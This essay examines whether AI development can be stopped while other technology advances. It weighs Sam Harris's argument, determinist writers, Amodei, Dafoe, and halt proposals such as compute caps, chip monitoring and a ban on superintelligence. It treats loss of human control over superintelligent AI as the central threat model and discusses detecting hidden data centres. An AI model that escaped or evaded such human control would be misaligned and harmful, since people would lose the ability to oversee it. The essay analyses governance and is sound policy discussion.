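# Whether AI Research Can Be Stopped While Other Technology Advances

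## The argument and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text, writing software or proving a theorem. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop some AI research, mostly because they fear that people would lose control of machines much more capable than themselves. Others argue that this is impossible because AI grows out of computing, computing grows out of the general effort to make useful things, and nobody can end that effort without wrecking the economy. The dispute is partly about politics and partly about how closely AI depends on the rest of technology.

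Sam Harris, an American writer with a doctorate in neuroscience, presented a well-known version of the second view at TEDSummit, a TED conference, in June 2016. His talk has more than six million views on TED's site.

### The two doors

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris asks his audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, people stop making progress in building intelligent machines because computer hardware and software "just stops getting better for some reason". The only causes he finds are disasters, such as a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid strike. He argues that intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will keep improving their technology whenever they can, and that only something that destroyed civilisation could stop them permanently. Behind the second door, machines keep improving until they become smarter than their makers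 and begin to improve themselves, and people may lose control of the process. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Harris (2015) had made the point more briefly a year earlier in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, writing that better computers will come "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way".

The talk rests on three assumptions: that intelligence is a product of information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their intelligent machines, and that humans do not stand at or near the peak of intelligence. Davey (2016) lists them in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks. The first and third concern what is physically possible. Whether AI research can be stopped depends almost entirely on the second.

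1. Intelligence and automation are extremely valuable. People want them in order to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer, to understand economies and to improve climate science.
2. People will therefore go on improving their technology as long as they are able to.
3. Improving technology includes improving intelligent machines.
4. Any steady rate of improvement, however slow, leads in the end to machines more intelligent than people.
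5. So either a catastrophe destroys the ability to improve technology, or people eventually build machines that surpass them.

The argument is most open to criticism at two steps. One is the inference that people will keep working on something because it is valuable. People sometimes leave valuable things alone because of the cost, the danger or the law, and Harris's own talk makes this step harder to defend, since he argues that these machines could destroy the people who build them. If the builders came to agree with him, much of the value that drives their effort would vanish. Harris answers that companies and governments will probably see themselves as being in a race and will do whatever is easiest first. That is plausible, but it changes the premise, because people now keep going partly out of fear that someone else will get there before them, as well as for the value of the technology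 itself.

The other link runs from technology in general to AI. Harris starts with "intelligent machines", describes them as hardware and software, defends the claim by referring to "our technology", and then returns to intelligent machines. Technology is a much broader category, so even if only a catastrophe could end all technical improvement, something less might end improvement in one kind of machine. A common reply is that Harris leaves out a third option, in which AI stops and other technology continues to advance. His defenders can say that AI is an unusual kind of machine because it depends on the same chips, programming methods and demand for automation as other technology.

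Harris's argument is only about a permanent stop, one that lasts "generation after generation". Even if it is sound, a pause of ten or thirty years could still be possible. Such a pause might matter a good deal on his own premises, because he insists that nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligent machines safely.

Harris also says that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". This is true of steady progress, but some progress continues forever without passing a given threshold. Machines that gain one unit of ability a year will eventually pass any threshold. Machines that gain one unit this year, half a unit next year and a quarter the year after improve forever, yet their total gain never exceeds two units (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Harris must therefore assume that gains won't shrink so fast that ability levels off below the human level.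 The human brain, which he cites, shows that matter can support general intelligence, but not that a given line of engineering will produce it.

Harris called for something like a Manhattan Project on AI, to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build the machines in line with human interests, on the assumption that someone would build them anyway. In 2016 he said there was "no brake to pull", but he has since discussed possible brakes on his podcast. In *Can We Survive AI?*, Harris (2025) discusses how to avert a catastrophe with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues against superintelligent AI. In an April episode, Harris (2026) discusses possible coordination between the United States and China on AI safety.

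### Kinds of AI

"Machines that are smarter than we are" could mean several things, and anyone proposing a halt has to choose one. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, across many fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, so a model stops being frontier AI when better ones overtake it, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

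Harris uses the first two ideas in much the same way. He notes that narrow systems already outperform people at many tasks, and he describes general intelligence as an ability to think flexibly across multiple domains. But he moves quickly from one to the other when he says that people who keep building systems that behave more and more intelligently will eventually build general intelligence. A chess program can improve for decades without learning to draft a contract. His conclusion follows only if some of the effort goes into general systems, or if methods from narrow work carry over to them. In 2026 a great deal of effort does go into general systems, but people choose to put their money and talent there, and a halt would try to change that choice.

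As of December 2026, frontier models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on tasks with checkable answers, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). Gains on this kind of task so far show no sign of levelling off. Models do worse where success depends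 on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Whether this already amounts to AGI depends on how one reads "most of the mental work people do". Current systems have the breadth but mostly do not yet perform well enough at ordinary jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they have clear criteria for success, and the human times are those of capable people new to the project. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no algorithm can score. In *The Most Important Charts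 in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he found that the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

If current frontier models count as AGI, a ban on AGI would take away products that people use every day. Otherwise, it would stop something that does not exist yet.

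### Compute, algorithms and data

Developers have three main inputs to work with, and most proposals for a halt aim at one or more of them. Compute is the processing power that goes into building and running a model. In training, a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data or earn a high score, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It comes from a simple multiplication:

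training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total number of computing operations (FLOP) that a set of chips performs, or on the number of AI chips in one place. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they run at 40% of full speed for 100 days. How much compute a given budget buys depends on price-performance, the number of computing operations per dollar of hardware.

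Algorithms are the methods for designing a model, training it, and letting it use tools or reason at length. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method gets from a given amount of compute. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the operations, a developer at the compute cap can train a model that would earlier have needed ten times the permitted amount. A limit on compute may therefore slow the growth of capability without setting an upper limit on it.

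Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, code, images and measurements. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success, so developers also need tasks whose results they can score. This helps explain why current models are better at some tasks than others. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

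Better algorithms come from research labour, and AI now supplies some of it. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) breaks this loop into stages: more capable models provide more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which yields more capable models. He sees the key question as whether the loop is strong enough to speed up even if compute stays fixed. He thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold it back.

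There is some evidence that the loop has started. METR estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimate and adds that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the estimate is anywhere near right, models are already speeding up work on their successors while they still fall short of people on judgment. This is not the order Harris described in his talk, where he expected machines to improve themselves once they were smarter than people.

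### Five possible halts

A halt is a binding stop to a specified kind of AI work, with no fixed end date. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. "Stopping AI" can refer to at least five different measures, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose a university team wants to train a new model that predicts how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein, to help chemists look for drugs. The model is narrow AI, and the team needs far less compute than a frontier developer.

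| Halt | What it would stop | The protein-folding model |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence only | Building AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work | Allowed |
| Larger frontier training runs | Training general models with more compute than a stated cap | Allowed |
| All research towards general AI | New general models of any size, and work on methods for building them | Allowed, but some of the team's methods might not be |
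| Advanced chips | Making the processors on which developers train large models | Allowed on chips that already exist |
| Technology in general | Improvement of any kind of tool or machine | Forbidden |

Only a halt to technology in general forbids the protein model outright. A compute cap that counted operations regardless of purpose would also cover a protein model if it were large enough. A halt to research towards general AI would need a legal definition that settles whether it covers a team whose better training method for proteins turns out to work just as well for language. A halt to advanced chips would let the protein team carry on, but on ageing hardware shared with everyone else who needs it. Researchers could also keep looking for better general methods on the chips they have, while hospitals, weather services and film studios, none of which is trying to build AGI, would face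 shortages.

Actual proposals do not always fit one row. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This pause has the narrowest target, but the group would pursue it by slowing research well before superintelligence arrives. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, would pause only one input. He argues in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), that AI companies should pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets against theft.

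Harris's claim that only a catastrophe could bring about a halt is easiest to accept if the halt covers all technology. His first door, which freezes all hardware and software, would be nearly as broad a halt. Narrower halts ask people to give up much less, so the value of technology as a whole is weaker evidence that only a catastrophe could bring them about. But they also leave people free to improve chips and methods that make whatever is banned cheaper to build.

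Even a narrow halt can affect the protein team indirectly. If the team uses a frontier model to write its code and plan its experiments, a cap on larger training runs limits it to today's model and whatever improvements developers can make under the cap. The folding model would still be legal, but the team may take longer to build it.

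## The case that AI advances as long as technology does

Harris's argument predates his talk. Since the early 1990s, several writers on technology have argued that advanced AI will follow from ordinary technical progress because it is useful and its foundations keep improving. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technologies arrive once they are useful and their foundations exist, whatever people decide.

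Supporters of this view often treat three claims as one: that someone will build advanced AI eventually, that someone will build it soon, and that no policy affects when it arrives. Each claim needs different evidence. A person who is sure that advanced AI will arrive eventually can still think that a treaty would delay it by fifty years. Someone else may expect it within five years only because no government is trying to stop it. A temporary pause would be pointless only if the third claim were true.

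### Bans and competitors

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought governments could not prevent this even if all of them understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

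This argument works well against a ban by one country. If every serious competitor accepts the same ban, though, none of them can get there first without cheating. A government could fear AI and still not know whether its rivals had stopped, so Vinge was probably right that fear would not be enough. He did not consider whether inspectors could find out.

Vinge also saw routes to superhuman intelligence that don't look like AI research. Better networks and interfaces make people more capable, and he thought this "intelligence amplification" was probably an easier route than pure AI. He also thought most of the people working on it did not recognise it as such. A law against thinking machines would not cover office software, the internet or nerve implants for patients, yet on his account all of these lead toward superhuman intelligence.

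He argued from competition that someone will build superhuman intelligence if it is possible, but he based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also said it might never arrive, because hardware could level off if engineers failed to automate the design of ever more complex machines. He left people some influence over the outcome, comparing them to someone who sets off an avalanche and has some freedom over how it starts.

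Seven years later Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up some technologies. In his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000) worried that the products of genetics, nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of atoms) and robotics might copy themselves and escape control. He considered colonising space and building defensive shields, but rejected both. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

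Joy did not expect this to be easy. Governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. He also warned that an arms race is very hard to end once begun. He and his critics mostly agreed on how strong these pressures were. Joy blamed them on habits, desires and the economic system, and he hoped people could resist them if they agreed on what they wanted.

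In *Promise + Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He argued that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also thought that abandoning a broad field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people.

Kurzweil did not believe that anyone could separate a broad field from the rest of technology. His example was nanotechnology, which results from a general trend towards smaller components and draws on many projects with unrelated aims, so nobody could cancel it as a single programme. He quoted Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had written that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Kurzweil agreed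 that the parts were inseparable, but he wanted to continue developing technology, while Kaczynski wanted to discard all of it. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also argued that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in all these fields.

His confidence about timing came from a theory about growth. Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from 2001, modelled computing with three quantities: V, the computing power that a given sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and N, total spending on computing. Power depends on knowledge, and people gain knowledge by using computers:

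V = C₁ × W

rate of increase of W = C₂ × N × V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives W a growth rate of C₁ × C₂ × N. If spending stays constant, knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next. Kurzweil assumed that spending also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate increase over time.

In the same equations, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so on Kurzweil's own assumptions a law that halved spending would halve the growth rate. He did not expect competing economies to accept such a law. In a passage that Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes, he wrote that stopping the trend would mean having to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

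Yet Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and said he disagreed with Joy about how broad a ban could usefully be. His examples suggest that a ban has little chance of working when it covers a field to which thousands of projects contribute, but a better chance when it targets a product that few legitimate projects need. By that rough test, a cap on the largest training runs has better prospects than a ban on all research towards general AI. A cap is also less likely to drive work underground, because a few researchers can work on algorithms in secret much more easily than a company can hide tens of thousands of chips.

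### Given enough time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease.

Bostrom's conjecture applies only if scientific and technological development continues. He does not say that it will, so the conjecture is consistent with a nuclear war, or a global freeze on all research, that prevents advanced AI for good. But the condition concerns technology in general, so if AI research stops while chips, neuroscience and mathematics keep improving, development has continued, and the conjecture implies that the stop will eventually fail. Bostrom's reason is that general progress makes neglected capabilities easier to reach. People may find an indirect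 route, or better tools and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

This is close to Harris's position, with the assumption made explicit. It is only a conjecture, and Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work, or people might never develop it even though they could have and other research continued. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would refute the conjecture in the second way, so citing the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail assumes the conclusion.

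Even if the conjecture is true, the delay could be long. Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it survives n years is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37% after one century and 5% after three. Such a ban will almost certainly fail eventually, but it is more likely than not to last 68 years. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that the yearly risk would rise as the forbidden technology became cheaper to build. Better inspection might lower it.

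In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil offer historical evidence for a stronger view. They think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses, because each invention depends on earlier ones and useful inventions are profitable. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put up barriers. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy.

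Barnett and colleagues base part of their case on simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They estimate that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

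Cases like these show that technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have invented the process. But these cases are much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone is told to stop, because Hall and Héroult both wanted cheap aluminium and no government tried to stop them. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out anything that nobody invented. The GPT-4 example supports the claim that AI arrives soon after its inputs do, at least while companies are free to buy as many chips as they can afford. It also suggests that a government wanting to delay the next advance should start by restricting chips.

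The essay's other evidence comes from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities on street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The essay compares this to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same design.

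This is decent evidence that people facing similar problems eventually find similar solutions, but it counts against the idea that they find them at about the same time. By 1519, people in Eurasia had used iron tools for more than two thousand years, while the Aztecs had none. Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but did not build carts. Barnett and colleagues could reply that carts are little use without animals to pull them. That is probably right, but it means that a technology's arrival depends on local conditions, which can include laws.

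The essay's better argument is that a technology is easier to restrict when it has substitutes. Countries can restrict nuclear power fairly easily because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams supply energy at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and many states built and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread. The essay explains the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation. The prediction therefore covers technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, which makes it possible to check against the record of earlier restrictions.

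Barnett and colleagues argue that AI tools that assist workers will not satisfy the demand for AI that replaces them if full automation is much more productive. They give the example of cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. The comparison is persuasive about what businesses would choose if the law let them choose.

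Despite its title, the essay allows that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and claims only that giving one up entirely seems beyond human ability. This claim is about whether a technology eventually arrives, so it leaves room for a long pause. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, published a reply within weeks. His *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) rejected total determinism and argued that people can still develop some technologies ahead of others.

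### Stopping now

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computation. In his view, if one company doesn't build it, others will, nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt.

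Amodei remarks that AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. This is a claim that AI would eventually arrive, and it would be true even if AI had taken another two centuries. His point about rival companies shows that one firm's restraint delays AI very little. Only the rivalry between states supports his claim that nobody can slow AI much, and that support depends on the lack of enforcement, a political condition in 2026 that could change.

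Amodei himself makes an exception. He thinks democracies can delay authoritarian countries by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment, then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. He calls the result a "slight moderation". But if control over chips can delay a rival by years, it might also help enforce an agreement. Amodei could answer that nobody can deny chips to the countries that control the supply, so those countries would still have to restrain themselves. He also sees a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, if clearer evidence of imminent danger appears.

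Amodei comes closest to saying that no policy affects when AI arrives, but even he expects some policies to shift the date by a few years. He and the founders of Mechanize run companies that build the technology they describe as inevitable. Their argument could still be right, but it is convenient for them because it implies that their own restraint would change little.

### How competition selects technologies

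As an academic, Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, studied why technology can seem beyond human control if people make every decision about it. He explained his answer in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation. Scholars who study individual inventions find people arguing, making choices and changing designs, while those who study centuries of history find trends that hardly seem to respond to anyone's choices. Dafoe thinks both groups may be right about the scale they study, and that military and economic competition connects the two scales.

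In Dafoe's account, a new technology makes a new way of living possible, and at first every group is free to ignore it. Then one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. The others face pressure to follow, and those that refuse tend to lose resources to those that adopt. Technology only opens the door, he says, and it is "competition that forces us through". Groups usually change course before they lose a war because they anticipate the result, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash.

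His main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunmakers not to make guns. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up firearms, since farmers kept many for hunting and protecting crops, but the country fell well behind Europe in military technology. Japan kept to this course for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about fifteen years a revolution had brought in a government that set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

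Dafoe calls Japan's choice "time limited" because it could last only as long as outsiders left the country alone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that the sea gave Japan much more freedom than a country on the Asian steppe would have had. On this view, people have real choices about technology, but how long those choices last depends on how much pressure they face from rivals. The argument supports the claim that strong competitors will eventually adopt whatever gives them an advantage, but it does not establish when. It also implies that anything that weakens competition will delay this.

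Dafoe allows for some choice. He told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era and that the world has more of a shared culture than it did a century ago, both of which could weaken the selection he describes. He said that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy AI only as far as was safe. He also thinks early decisions about infrastructure matter, because once people have invested money and expertise in one path, it is harder to switch to another.

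Dafoe is more doubtful about steering technology by getting safer inventions to arrive first. Someone would have to identify two workable paths and foresee where each would lead, and finding even one is hard enough that a business can be built on it. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He guesses that without them, commercial demand might have produced the same kind of technique about two years later.

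He argues that the cost of compute determines roughly when AI breakthroughs happen. Some of the central ideas behind neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with it, so someone was likely to find the missing methods soon. This is good evidence that breakthroughs follow cheap compute, but what a government can do about them depends on whether it can keep large amounts of compute scarce.

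The comparison with Japan is also limited, because Perry came from a country that had never agreed to Japan's restrictions. A halt that included every country able to build frontier AI would face no such outsider at first, so the immediate danger would be a member cheating. As chips and methods improved, more countries and companies would become able to build frontier AI, and the halt would have to include them too.

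## The case that AI can be stopped on its own

People who think a halt to AI is possible point to a third option that Harris leaves out: people could stop building more capable AI but keep improving medicines, batteries and bridges. People could always be improving some technology without always improving AI, just as a café can always serve soup without always serving tomato soup.

Nuclear power is a rough precedent. According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, American regulation made new reactors uneconomical and probably slowed growth, but the economy kept growing through other industries. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everybody. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the book's online supplement, they suggest that a society worried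 about losing progress could speed it up elsewhere, for instance by building more nuclear plants and letting biochemists run more experiments.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, for treating the rapid growth of computer hardware as a sign of how all technology grows. This view makes "technology" a single thing with its own fate, and anyone who holds it will find it hard to imagine one branch stopping.

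Harris could still be right about AI. Its value, or competition between states, might make it the one technology that nobody can stop. To show otherwise, supporters of a halt need evidence that people hold back from valuable things.

### Valuable technologies that people leave alone

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected some of that evidence in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Many possible machines are worthless, and she thinks an AI likely to destroy its makers is one of them, because nobody has an economic incentive to build something that leaves them worse off. She also lists valuable technologies that she guesses have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and much of medicine. She writes that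 American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Sometimes a technology stalls without anyone objecting to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

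Penicillin did eventually arrive, and most of the technologies on Grace's list are moving slowly rather than abandoned, but she counts a delay as a success. She suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat every force as either zero or unlimited, so a temporary halt seems worthless to them. Even two extra years would give safety researchers more time, and public opinion or relations between countries could change in the meantime. She tentatively favours slowing AI, but her main claim is that nobody should dismiss the idea without thinking it through.

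Grace also thinks that people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a world government or a treaty that every party has a reason to break. People often behave alike without either. Almost everybody avoids eating sand because they don't want to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look strange. Governments with similar interests can also arrive at similar rules separately. Few countries pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though they have no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

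This kind of coordination works badly when there are exceptions. One person who eats sand harms nobody else, but a single company that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could harm everyone. So besides general reluctance, a halt to AI would require that regulators can recognise the dangerous work, that this work depends on things few people have, and that enough governments fear the result.

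### Recognising the dangerous work

The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. By 2026 the institute counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

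The prohibition has supporters on both sides of American politics. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, along with five Nobel laureates. In the institute's poll, released at the same time, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The poll is evidence that the aim is popular in the United States, though people might answer differently if they knew what they would have to give up.

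The signatories would allow some AI development to continue. Hardin says they want controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. Russell says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. It would still be a halt, because it would bind developers until both scientists and the public agreed.

However, the institute has not settled what it wants to prohibit. The Statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks, while Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* of them. A model that beat every human at 60% of cognitive tasks would be illegal only under Hardin's definition.

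In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, and conclude that preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping AI research and development entirely. They would therefore draw the line well short of any plausible danger. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, they suggest that nobody should own more than about eight Nvidia H100 AI chips without monitoring. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They would rather set the limit too low, and have a few people lose interesting projects, than set it too high, which they believe would lead to everybody's death.

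The ban's proponents call it narrowly targeted. Under it, people could keep using today's chatbots, and companies could keep making self-driving cars. Most people don't own a rack of AI chips, so they would notice only that ChatGPT was updated less often. Medical AI would be exempt if it had adequate oversight and avoided "dangerous generality".

The two descriptions are compatible, because the ban would take little away from consumers at first but would forbid a great deal of research. The university team with the protein-folding model could probably continue, though if it needed more than eight H100s, it would have to work on monitored machines and persuade an official that its methods were not too general. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that better ways of checking what chips are doing would let governments permit more activities, so how much the ban restricted would depend partly on inspection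 technology.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a narrower ban. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for banning superintelligence everywhere but only regulating and monitoring its precursors, the chips, methods and existing models that might lead to it, because these have scientific, economic and military uses. They oppose a US-only ban on new data centres, since companies could put the money into better algorithms or build abroad.

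Still, even their narrower ban could affect ordinary business. They propose penalties for countries that break the agreement, including sanctions on those that "automate too much of their economy". A government would need a way to measure how much automation is too much, and a bank or a car factory could exceed that limit without ever having tried to build superintelligence.

The best objection to this first assumption came from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who could not see how existing AI research could continue under a rule that forbids a system until somebody proves it safe. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier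 to put into practice. He was right, because an inspector can see children working in a factory, but nobody can tell from a half-trained model how capable its successor will be.

Mowshowitz would forbid only projects with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He notes that many critics of the Statement think superintelligence is far away, and if they are right, such a rule would barely affect the next few years of work. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because as models take on longer tasks and more of the work of AI research, a regulator could reasonably suspect that more and more training runs might produce superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed rule avoids this problem but forbids a lot of work that is probably harmless.

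### Chips and data centres

Supporters of a halt have better evidence that frontier AI depends on scarce hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips running for months. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips. It needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and each one weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

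Large data centres are also hard to hide. Each chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a government that puts its chips inside a mountain and runs them on diesel generators. By their rough calculation, 10,000 chips would need about one tanker of fuel every day, and 200,000 would need twenty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti describes how the Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

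These facts also help separate AI from the rest of computing. Some factories make both phone chips and AI chips, but Yudkowsky and Soares say the two differ enough that inspectors could check that a factory was making no AI chips. Scientists also use AI chips for physics and weather simulations, so the separation is not complete. But Nvidia's sales rose so much with the AI boom that these uses must account for a small share of them.

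An obvious objection is that rising algorithmic efficiency will eventually put dangerous models within reach of too many people. Leahy and Alfour themselves cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's early language model GPT-2 may have cost around $43,000 to train and that an equivalent now costs about $73, nearly 600 times less. If methods alone improved that much again, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 170. Inspectors could not find 170 chips by satellite, though the owner would still be far over the eight-chip limit.

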